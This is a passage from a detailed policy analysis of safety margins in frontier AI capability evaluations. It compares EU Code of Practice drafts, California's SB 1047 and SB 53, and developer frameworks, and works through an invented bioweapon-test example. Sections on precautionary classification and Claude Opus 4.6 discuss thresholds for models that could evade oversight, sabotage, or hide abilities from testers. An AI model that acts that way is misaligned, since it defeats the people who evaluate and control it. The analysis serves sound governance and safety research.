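The second draft, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, already required a company to explain why it expected its mitigations to make an unacceptable risk acceptable, "accounting for a margin of safety". It also set numerical targets for elicitation effort. For tests of the most severe risks, the target for engineering hours was 75% of the level on the company's largest project outside safety, and for lower tiers it was 33%.

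The third draft, published in March 2025, dropped those targets. The drafters said that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many companies and would not be sufficient. This objection is reasonable, because a team can spend thousands of hours on a poor method. But the targets were the only figures for how much effort a company should make, and the standard that replaced them depends on what experts consider state of the art.

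The same draft had a separate measure on safety margins, which was more specific than the final text in several ways.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the margin applies | Risk analysis | Decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Width | "Sufficiently wide" and appropriate to the risk | Appropriate to the risk |
| Form | A number where possible, otherwise a description or another approach | Not specified |
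| Methods | State of the art, where available | Not specified |
| More elicitation as an alternative | Allowed where a numerical margin is not possible | Not mentioned |
| Later gains in capability | Included | Included |
| Mitigations | General uncertainty about their results | Specific examples of how they can fail |

The third draft would have required signatories to make their best effort to express the margin as a percentage or proportion where possible. The drafters called margins crucial but noted that the practice was still developing, so they allowed companies to use a description instead. The final text allows either, so a company that writes "a cautious margin" rather than "15 points" no longer has to show that a number was impossible.

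The final text is better in that it connects the margin directly to the decision to proceed, so a company can't calculate a margin and then ignore it when deciding whether to release the model. It is also clearer about mitigations, because it lists the ways people can defeat them.

One submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that many of the systemic risk commitments in the draft code were "overly prescriptive" or duplicative and would lock in practices that were changing quickly. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, commenting on the third draft, welcomed the rules on risk acceptance criteria because they made release decisions more transparent, but objected to two of the chosen risk categories and to weaker transparency requirements overall. The final wording on margins partly addresses the first submission's complaint, since it leaves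 companies free to change their methods.

METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the final chapter, that companies can use as a starting point. It has sections on accepting risk and on similarly safe models, with some example wording and some placeholders for the company to fill in. METR cautioned that the sample might not fully comply with the code.

### No size, unit or confidence level

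The final text does not specify how large the margin should be, what unit to measure it in, or how confident the signatory must be that the true risk is acceptable. It also gives no method for combining different kinds of uncertainty, though the choice of method can determine the outcome.

Suppose the model scores 48 out of 100, which is 12 points below the tier at 60. To be 95% confident that random error has not hidden a score above the tier, the signatory needs a margin of about 8 points. It allows another 6 points for under-elicitation and 5 for later gains. Adding the three figures gives a margin of 19 points, so the model fails. Combining them as independent random errors gives a margin of √(8² + 6² + 5²), or about 11 points, so the model passes.

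Simple addition may be too cautious, because all three problems are unlikely to be at their worst together. The square-root method gives too small a margin, because it treats errors as equally likely to go in either direction, but under-elicitation and later gains almost always make a model more dangerous than its score suggests. A better method would add the gains the signatory expects and then allow for uncertainty around that total. The code permits any of these methods if the signatory can defend the result as appropriate.

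Two companies with the same model could therefore reach opposite decisions, and an outsider would struggle to compare those decisions. The second draft would have required tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The drafters removed this because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently. A 10-point margin at one company may now be wider than a 20-point margin at another, depending on their tests.

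The European Commission's third draft includes the principle that providers should clearly understand how to meet each measure. By that standard, the lack of a figure for the safety margin is a weakness. The draft also includes the principle that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". This supports a wider margin for a poorly understood pathogen test than for a well-tested and less severe risk, but it doesn't set a figure for either.

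As with SB 1047, there was good reason not to set a margin in test points, because a fixed number would soon have been out of date. A confidence level would have lasted longer, such as a requirement of 95% confidence that a capable user would not reach the next tier before the next report. Companies could then have kept their own tests and units, though they would still have disagreed about how to estimate the probability. The AI Office could supply such a standard without rewriting the code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act.

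### Does better elicitation allow a smaller margin?

Better elicitation can justify a smaller allowance for under-elicitation, but it doesn't necessarily make the model easier to approve. Suppose a model scores 42 on a basic test and the signatory thinks the test may have missed 12 points. After the signatory fine-tunes the model and raises the token budget, the model scores 48, and the signatory thinks the test may still have missed 6. The allowance has halved because the signatory has now measured 6 of the points it had guessed at, but its estimate of what a user could reach is still 54.

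If independent evaluators then try several new methods and find nothing more, the signatory could reasonably reduce its allowance to 3 points, which would lower the estimate to 51. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, the signatory has no basis for reducing the allowance. The other parts of the margin stay the same in either case.

The third draft treated extra spending on elicitation as a possible substitute for a numerical margin. The final text drops that wording and requires state-of-the-art elicitation. A signatory therefore can't justify a smaller margin merely by doing the required testing, and has to show how much uncertainty remains afterwards.

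A company that tests poorly should use a larger margin, but it has less evidence of what it missed, so it may choose a small one in good faith. The compulsory elicitation standard and the independent evaluation are the main protections against this. They matter most when a company has no retests of older models to check its estimate against.

### Counting the same uncertainty twice

A cautious signatory could also make its margin too large by counting the same problem more than once. Suppose it allows 9 points because its older models scored 9 points higher on average when it retested them. That figure already covers both under-elicitation and later gains. If the signatory then adds 6 points for under-elicitation and 5 for later gains, it has a 20-point margin for problems that probably justify about 10.

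The test and the margin can overlap in the same way. The glossary defines elicitation by the capabilities someone can "likely" attain, so testers might include a hacking library they expect customers to add soon. If the library raises the score from 48 to 53, the company should not count those 5 points again in the margin as a later gain. The third draft made this mistake easier because it required testers to elicit "reasonably foreseeable" capabilities as well as current ones, while the margin also had to cover later improvements. The final text removed those words from the rules on elicitation.

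A tier can also include an unstated margin. If experts think the danger begins at 60 and the company sets its tier at 50 to be careful, it has already built in a 10-point margin. The third draft recognised conservative milestones as a form of safety margin. Under the final text, the company could still argue that its tier includes a margin, but it would have to disclose that the danger level was 60. Otherwise the AI Office could reasonably take 50 as the danger level and expect a further margin below it.

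The code only requires a margin to "take into account" each kind of uncertainty, so a signatory doesn't have to add a separate amount for each. The safest approach is to list each allowance once in the Model Report, with the evidence for it and the place where it enters the calculation. Where two estimates overlap, the signatory could use the larger one. In the retesting example, it would allow 11 points for under-elicitation and later gains together, instead of 9 or 20, before any allowance for random error.

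## What developers' published frameworks promise about margins

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets the size of a safety margin, so outsiders who want to judge a developer's caution have to start with the developer's own documents. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research company) had in force in late 2026 give no figure either. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins", and Google DeepMind keeps a "safety buffer" below its most serious thresholds. Anthropic once had a numerical buffer, but its main safety policy no longer names a margin.

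### Which documents bind the developer

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. In it, OpenAI promises a safety margin, as the EU code requires. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, so California's Attorney General can argue that the promise is enforceable under that law too.

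Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained that its Frontier Compliance Framework is for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework has tiers for judging a model's capabilities and describes the company's approach to mitigations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, explains the company's wider reasoning about risk. SB 53 probably doesn't oblige the company to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

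The table compares these two documents with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. The Anthropic column covers the voluntary policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | None named | "Appropriate safety margins" | "Safety buffer" and alert thresholds |
| Size | None | Judgement | Judgement |
| Elicitation | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Treats one-time results as a lower bound | Seeks to apply appropriate scaffolding, test-time compute and other aids |
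| Later changes | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model | Updates its EU report if changes materially undermine the case for release | Checks new versions after further training; reassesses if gains could undermine the case for release |
| Threshold that the developer cannot rule out | No general rule | Has treated such models as over the threshold | No general rule, but one level applies in case of doubt |

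### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a buffer meant to keep a model far enough below a threshold that a sixfold increase in training scale would not be expected to take it across. Anthropic measures scale in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computing. A model trained with three times the computing and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

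Part of such a buffer covers a model's growth between tests. If a company tests at every fourfold increase in scale, as in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model could grow almost fourfold between tests. A sixfold buffer then leaves a factor of only 1.5 for errors in the test.

The buffer was set at a sixfold increase in training compute, but its size in test points depended on the test. Such an increase would add about 7 points on the maths test in Davidson and colleagues' survey, and about 14 on a test where scores rise twice as fast. A model that scores 48 would therefore stay below a threshold of 60 on the first test, at 55, but exceed it on the second, at 62.

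Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, along with a rule that testers should spend 1% of compute on elicitation. It explained that specific methods can go out of date, and that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. Testers instead had to match the effort Anthropic expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

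The company also admitted that it had not fully followed the old policy. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Later results from McFadyen and colleagues show that leaving out repeated attempts can matter a great deal.

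After this change, a model could go ahead with the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, in the words of the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model that had passed a threshold needed stronger safeguards. This was still a margin, but outsiders could no longer check it against a number. Anthropic had good reason to abandon a figure it could not measure, but it could still have published its estimate of each model's distance from the thresholds and the uncertainty in that estimate.

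### Precautionary classification

A developer that uses precautionary classification treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. A developer that uses a numerical margin instead acts at a fixed distance from the threshold, however strong its evidence is.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *s* be the model's score and *T* the threshold. With a fixed margin *m*, the developer acts if

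*s* + *m* ≥ *T*.

With precautionary classification, one way to write the rule is

*s* + *b* + *zσ* ≥ *T*,

where *b* is the further gain that the developer expects a capable user to achieve, *σ* is the standard error of the estimate, and *z* depends on how confident the developer wants to be. For 95% confidence that the true figure is below the threshold, *z* is about 1.64.

Suppose the developer expects users to add 6 points to the model's score of 48 on the hacking test, which has a threshold of 60. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points, so the developer adds another 8 points for sampling error. The total is 62, and the developer treats the model as over the threshold. With 400 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the total falls to 58, so the developer can treat the model as below the threshold. A fixed margin of 10 points would put the model below the threshold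 in both cases, even though the smaller test is much weaker evidence.

Precautionary classification therefore gives a developer a reason to test better. But "cannot rule out" has no exact meaning until someone chooses a confidence level, and none of the three frameworks gives one. If the developer wanted 99.9% confidence, the model would be classified as over the threshold even with 400 tasks.

Companies have used this approach most visibly for biological risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took a precautionary approach. Each decided that its model might have reached the company's threshold for helping people without expert training make biological weapons, and added safeguards.

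OpenAI's framework gives precautionary classification as an example of its safety margins. The company writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This describes past practice and does not commit OpenAI to doing the same with its next model.

Google DeepMind uses this approach to define one of its levels, which covers a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that, without further mitigations, the model could significantly undermine human control. One of Anthropic's thresholds similarly applies once it is "plausible" that a widely trusted model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Doubt is a sensible trigger for these risks because a model that can evade oversight might also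 be able to hide its abilities from testers.

Precautionary classification is easiest when a developer already has suitable safeguards, since it can switch them on and release the model. It is much harder when the next step is to stop training or delay a product for months, which gives the company a strong reason to decide that it can rule out the threshold after all. The method also becomes less informative as tests saturate, because the developer then can't rule out the threshold for any new model.

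### Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold that was hard to rule out

Anthropic had to make a difficult decision of this kind in February 2026. Its policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

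Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's time horizon estimate for the same model has a very wide range, which shows why ruling this out is difficult.

As well as relying on that judgement, the company published a report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk on 10 February. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

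As a compromise between the two classifications, Anthropic kept the model officially below the threshold but did much of the work that crossing it would have required. The promise was easier to apply than the threshold, because it is simpler to tell whether a new model is clearly better than Opus 4.5 than whether it could replace a junior researcher. The comparison was always with Opus 4.5, so small improvements could not add up to a large one without triggering the promise. But the extra work was a report, so the promise would not have stopped the release if the model had been over the threshold.

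### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

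Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do frontier safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

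The most important change for safety margins is that the policy no longer includes a test of whether a model is "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it estimates the risk that remains after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, but the policy does not require it to say how far it is from them.

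In some ways the new policy is stricter. Every three to six months, Anthropic must produce a Risk Report covering all of its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It must also describe how well its mitigations work and report noteworthy changes to them. These reports can reveal weaknesses that a simple finding of "below the threshold" would hide. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete copy and publish their comments.

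The revision also allows what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, in which the company can argue that its model adds relatively little to the risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose. If this argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. A model released on this basis might have no safety margin, because the remaining risk could be higher than Anthropic would accept if it were the only developer.

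Every company can make the same argument. If three developers each point to the other two, none has to stop, and their thresholds no longer limit anyone. Part of Anthropic's reply to this objection is in an appendix to the policy. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. These commitments answer the objection only when Anthropic has good information about its rivals, and the company admits that it often will not.

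When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, explaining that its thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels. But the old commitment, like the protocol rules in the June 2024 text of SB 1047, had the advantage of setting the standard before the company saw the results.

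A developer can also change a margin by moving the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research, part of which requires AI progress to reach double its earlier pace. This part would not be met if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasonably wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, but the clarification also rules out one way of crossing it. Earlier or more easily measured thresholds would create a margin, and the policy suggests that they "may be sensible", but it does not add any.

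### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to an early-warning margin. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

When a model passes an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's disclosure, reports that this recent model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google stated that the model had not reached the critical level and that mitigations remained active.

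A model in this position is not automatically subject to stricter release conditions. Under the framework, a model poses an acceptable risk if it has reached neither a critical level nor a lower "tracked" level. Suppose the alert threshold is 50 hacking tasks and the critical level is 60. If a model scored 55, Google DeepMind would examine it more closely and prepare a response plan, but could release it after concluding that its true capability was still below 60. The buffer therefore mainly affects when the company investigates, rather than what it may release. The EU code requires a signatory to apply its margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, so this buffer may not be enough by itself to meet that requirement.

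If the company finds that a model has passed the alert threshold but is still far from the critical level, its response plan may include updating the threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate". Raising the threshold makes sense if the first alert was far too early, but the company would decide this after seeing a model's results, when a higher threshold would save it work. It can also adjust the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

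In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind tied each alert threshold to a set of tests. The current version also lets it use expert assessments and other information. This could catch a danger that the tests miss, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed an alert threshold. The current version is stronger on elicitation because it adds test-time compute to the aids that testers should give a model. This matters given how much a larger token budget raised scores in AISI's hacking tests.

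Google DeepMind recognises that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own risk assessors do, so it calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up that research. For its AI research capability levels, it may also use evidence of its own progress. This evidence avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it can come late, because a model reaches the first of these levels only when Google has already used it to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates.

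The tracked levels, which Google DeepMind added in April 2026, cover significant harm that falls short of severe. They have their own definitions and mitigations, so they are not margins for the critical levels, but they may bring in precautions earlier. When it introduced the previous version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that it applies some mitigations before models reach critical levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

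### OpenAI's unstated margin

OpenAI says more than the other two companies about why it needs a margin. In its framework, it treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound because better scaffolding and elicitation can reveal abilities after the test. This is sound, but a lower bound cannot show that a model is below a threshold. To show that, OpenAI would also need an estimate of the most that a capable user could achieve, and it does not explain in the framework how it makes one.

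Before release, the company runs automated tests with scores, chosen in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. The published framework does not give these scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

OpenAI's framework describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires developers to address. The company considers the field too new for them and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Without a tier, the framework gives no point from which to measure a safety margin for this risk.

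OpenAI's rule on six-monthly updates is also narrower than the code's. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the code also requires the model's tendencies and available tools to be unchanged. OpenAI plans to update its report if the way it integrates a model into its own systems materially increases the risk, but it does not give customers' own tools as an example. Whether the hacking library that raised a score from 48 to 62 would prompt an update would depend largely on whether OpenAI counted the gain as a change in the model's capabilities.

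### What the distance is measured from

All three companies use baselines that stay the same when a competitor releases a better model. This avoids a problem in the June 2024 text of SB 1047, where help from exempt models could raise the baseline for the next model. OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind measures the help its models give to misusers against a world without generative AI.

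Competitors' models can still affect what happens after a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind may consider whether another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own model would then be less likely to add much risk. Anthropic can use marginal risk analysis similarly. A fixed baseline keeps capability measurements comparable over time, but it does not prevent a company from accepting more risk as its rivals do.

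### Meta and other developers

Meta, which has not signed the EU code, has used a wider gap. In November 2025, its framework had three levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Meta could release a model at the moderate level. It would not release a model at the high level, which gave significant help with a catastrophic attack but could not yet uniquely make such an attack possible. At the critical level, Meta would stop development.

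The high level works as a margin because Meta would withhold a model before it reached the critical level. Unlike Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, it directly limits release. The margin's width depends on Meta's judgement of what counts as "significant" help.

The "margin of security" in xAI's June 2026 revision is also a matter of judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared twelve companies' policies before Anthropic rewrote its own, lists Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among those that address elicitation. A developer with a good elicitation policy but no safety margin has no stated allowance for what its testers miss.

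### METR's sample framework

METR's sample framework shows how a company could respond to the EU code more directly. Its section on accepting risk would commit the company to a margin for each risk, and it adopts the code's list of uncertainties that the margin must cover. It also suggests using past experience to judge how much a test has missed. OpenAI's framework has no such list of uncertainties, and Google DeepMind's mentions later improvements and failed mitigations only as factors that its assessors "could" consider.

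Even so, METR's wording, like the code's, gives no size, unit or confidence level for the margin. Other parts of the sample would make a margin easier to measure. For example, one possible tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An outsider could test whether a model has reached that level, whereas the phrase "substantial capability uplift" in one of OpenAI's tiers is more open to dispute.

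Measuring whether a model has reached a tier still depends on good elicitation. If AISI's hacking tasks are comparable to the ones METR has in mind, the most capable models AISI tested would be past the eight-hour tier with a large token budget, but might appear below it with a small one.

The sample in METR's November 2025 update calls for a light test at every doubling of effective compute. A margin then has to cover less growth between tests than it would if tests came at every fourfold increase. The sample also calls for checks after each stage of later training and before a model is given new tools.

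The sample has spaces for a forecast of when the company will exceed its highest current tier, with 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates. A company could use these dates to check its margin. If its next full assessment is six months away but it sees a 10% chance that its models will exceed the tier within four months, it would have to test sooner, add mitigations early or openly accept that chance.

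METR also turns precautionary classification into a rule for future models. If a model performs about as well on biological tests as the three models that companies placed in the tier as a precaution, the developer presumes that it belongs there too. Only new evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people, can overturn that presumption.

METR states that it does not believe the sample policy is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied it would still have to choose its own margins, but would commit in advance to more of the tests and presumptions behind them.

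## Applying each text to the same test result

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and tests whether it can give practical help with making a biological weapon. The model answers 176 of 400 questions correctly, or 44%, and the developer's threshold is 60%. All numbers about this model, its developer and its users are invented.

Training took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million. The developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has signed the EU code, so all the texts cover it. Its records show that outside experts raised its earlier models' scores by an average of 6 points, using better prompts and fine-tuning. New tools and further training then added another 8 points on top of that within six months of release. Assume too that everyone accepts 60% as the point where the model becomes dangerous, although in practice people would argue about that as well.

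### The arithmetic

The standard error of the score is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval around the 44% score runs from 39.1% to 48.9%. A cautious developer starts from the upper end and adds the gains it expects.

| Step (all figures invented) | Points added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | – | 44.0% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 4.9 | 48.9% |
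| Better elicitation by outside experts | 6 | 54.9% |
| Tools and further training within six months | 8 | 62.9% |

The total passes 60% only in the last row, so the answer depends on whether later modifications count.

The developer adds the two gains in full because it expects both to happen, and both raise the score. But independent random errors partly cancel out, because one estimate may be too high while another is too low. The gains of 6 and 8 points are estimates, although the table treats them as exact. If their standard errors are 2 and 3 points, combining them with the 2.5 points of sampling error gives a total of √(2.5² + 2² + 3²), or about 4.4 points. Simple addition would give 7.5 points.

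The central estimate for six months after release is 44 + 6 + 8, or 58%, with a 95% range from about 49% to 67%. If the errors follow a normal curve, there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance that users can get the model to 60% or more by then. Without the later gains, the central estimate is 50% and the chance of reaching 60% is about 1 in 1,000. These figures are too optimistic if the errors are related, for example if a model that responds unusually well to expert prompting also responds unusually well to new tools.

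If the developer treated the expected gains as random errors too, it would get a combined margin of √(4.9² + 6² + 8²), or 11.1 points. The total would then be 55.1%, and the model would wrongly appear to pass.

### SB 1047 on 5 June 2024

This developer would probably have failed to qualify for the limited duty exemption. The 5 June text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), took both expert elicitation and later modifications into account. It set no time limit on those modifications, so the developer might have had to look further ahead than six months. Even the central estimate of 58% is close to the threshold before the developer adds a margin. To claim the exemption, the developer would have had to describe a 2 in 3 chance of staying below the threshold as reasonable assurance.

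The developer could not easily have claimed the exemption before training either. The LessWrong post *thoughts on sb 1047* predicted that only a few organisations, perhaps three, would have to take precautions until they could reasonably claim an exemption, and that others could claim one immediately by arguing that they were training a weaker model. A frontier developer would have been among those few.

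Failing to qualify for the exemption brought further duties but did not automatically ban the model. Before release, the developer had to implement reasonable safeguards to stop people from using a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm, or from making a derivative model that was used to cause one. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model and the user responsible. It could then release the model unless an unreasonable risk remained. If refusals and filters held outsiders to 20% on the test, even when the outsiders tried to get around them, the developer could probably have sold access through its own servers. Publishing the weights would have been harder to justify.

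The developer would have defined a passing result in its protocol before training. Suppose a model qualified for the exemption only if its total, after all allowances, was below 55%. With a total of 62.9%, the model fails by 7.9 percentage points, and the developer could not have changed that threshold without sending the state a revised protocol.

After testing, the developer had to send the state a certificate with its methods, its results and the basis for its decision on the exemption, even if it decided the model did not qualify. A second certificate, due every year, had to describe any hazardous capabilities the model "may reasonably possess" and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. The developer signed both under penalty of perjury, so it would have been risky to report the 44% and knowingly conceal the forecast of 62.9%.

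A developer might have stopped at 54.9% and claimed the exemption anyway. The bill listed whose findings made a test weakness foreseeable, and the developer's own records were not on the list. But the bill did not say the list was complete, so a court could still have considered those records.

### SB 1047 as passed

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 had no exemption based on test results and did not require a safety margin. The 8-point gain still mattered because the developer's safety protocol had to cover post-training modifications. A developer that ignored such gains in its own earlier models would have struggled to show reasonable care.

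However, it did not have to add the 8 points to the score or compare the total with 60%. It could have written that it expected some improvement after release, that its safeguards limited outsiders to 20%, and that it would retest the model every three months. With that plan, it could probably have offered the model on its own servers. If it had published the weights, it could not have relied on the safeguards or the retests, so a 1 in 3 chance of crossing the threshold would have been much harder to defend.

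The developer had to send the Attorney General a statement within 30 days of first using or releasing the model for more than training and evaluation. The statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, had to assess the risk that following the protocol might not prevent a critical harm. This was the closest the final bill came to requiring a safety margin. An honest assessment would have mentioned the model's likely capability gains after release, but the developer could have described them without giving a number.

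Under the bill's main penalty, a developer could have owed up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation, or $15 million in this case. The penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the developer had carelessly left out the 8 points and no such harm or threat followed, the Attorney General could have asked for a court order but not for this penalty.

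### SB 53 with and without a buffer

Under SB 53, the outcome depends on the developer's framework. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to add safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more, and does not mention a margin. The model scored 44%, so the developer can release it without those safeguards. The developer does not have to mention the 6 or the 8 points in its transparency report.

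The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the formal name of SB 53, does bar the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The developer could truthfully say that the model scored below the threshold. Claiming that the model cannot give meaningful help with biological weapons would be much riskier, because the company's own records point to a possible score of 62.9% within six months.

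Now suppose the framework promises added safeguards for any model less than 15 points below the threshold, meaning any model above 45%. The test score of 44% is below that line, but the upper end of the interval, 48.9%, is above it. The developer can release the model as it is if the promise refers to the test score, but must add the safeguards first if it refers to the upper end. A promise about "the model's capability" could mean either. Going by sampling error alone, there is about a 34% chance that the model's true score is above 45%.

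If the score stayed at 44%, the developer would need a test of about 9,500 questions to bring the upper end of the interval below 45%. It would be easier to state in the framework whether the score or the upper end of the interval counts. If the developer chose the upper end and kept the 400-question test, only models that scored about 40% or less would pass, so the 15-point buffer would effectively be about 20 points.

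The 15-point buffer is also too small to cover what the developer itself forecasts. Sampling error, elicitation and later gains add up to 18.9 points, which would put the line at 41.1%. A developer that applies the buffer to the raw score can therefore keep its promise and still release a model that it has good reason to think may cross the threshold.

If the promise refers to the upper end, a developer that releases the model without the safeguards has broken its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than 1% of what this model cost to train. Unlike the main penalty in the final version of SB 1047, this penalty does not require any harm or imminent threat.

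### The EU code

A signatory must use state-of-the-art elicitation on the new model, rather than just add the 6 points that experts gained on its earlier models. Suppose the score then rises from 44% to 50%, as forecast. The upper end of the 95% interval is again 54.9%, but the signatory has now measured the 6 points. Its safety margin must also account for improvements after the assessment, so the signatory adds the 8 points and reaches 62.9%, above its systemic risk tier at 60%.

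The signatory might instead use the central estimate of 58% and call the remaining 2 points its margin. The code does not rule this out, because it sets no confidence level, but a 1 in 3 chance of passing a tier for biological weapons would be hard to defend as "appropriate". In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation without having to disclose these choices as decisions. Here the AI Office should be able to see part of the decision, because the signatory must give details of its margin in the Model Report.

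Mitigations may still make the risk acceptable. Suppose refusals and filters hold ordinary users to 20%, and skilled attackers reach 31% after several weeks. The upper end of the interval for the attackers is about 35.5%, or 43.5% after adding 8 points for later gains. The signatory could reasonably release the model on its own servers if it also had good evidence that no likely attack would restore the full 50%. If it published the weights, the 62.9% figure would apply again.

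Retesting sooner could also change the result. If later gains arrive at a steady pace, the model will gain only 4 points in the first three months, reaching 58.9%. A signatory that hosts the model could plan a new assessment after three months and hold back new tools until then. The plan would fail if a single new technique added all 8 points in the first week. The signatory would also have to plan for the following three months, because the code requires it to act before proceeding if it can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable. It would need stronger safeguards or tighter access ready by the time of the retest.

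For the three-month plan, one condition the signatory has to list in its Model Report is that the justification fails if later changes add more than 5.1 points, the gap between 54.9% and 60%. Samwald and colleagues also require a description of the techniques the signatory intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office could compare those plans with the 8-point forecast and can ask for more detail if it needs it. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

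### An outsider fine-tunes the model

Suppose the developer published the weights, whether or not it should have. Four months later, an outsider spends $200,000 fine-tuning a copy on specialist material, and the new version scores 63%. Nobody has yet used it to cause harm.

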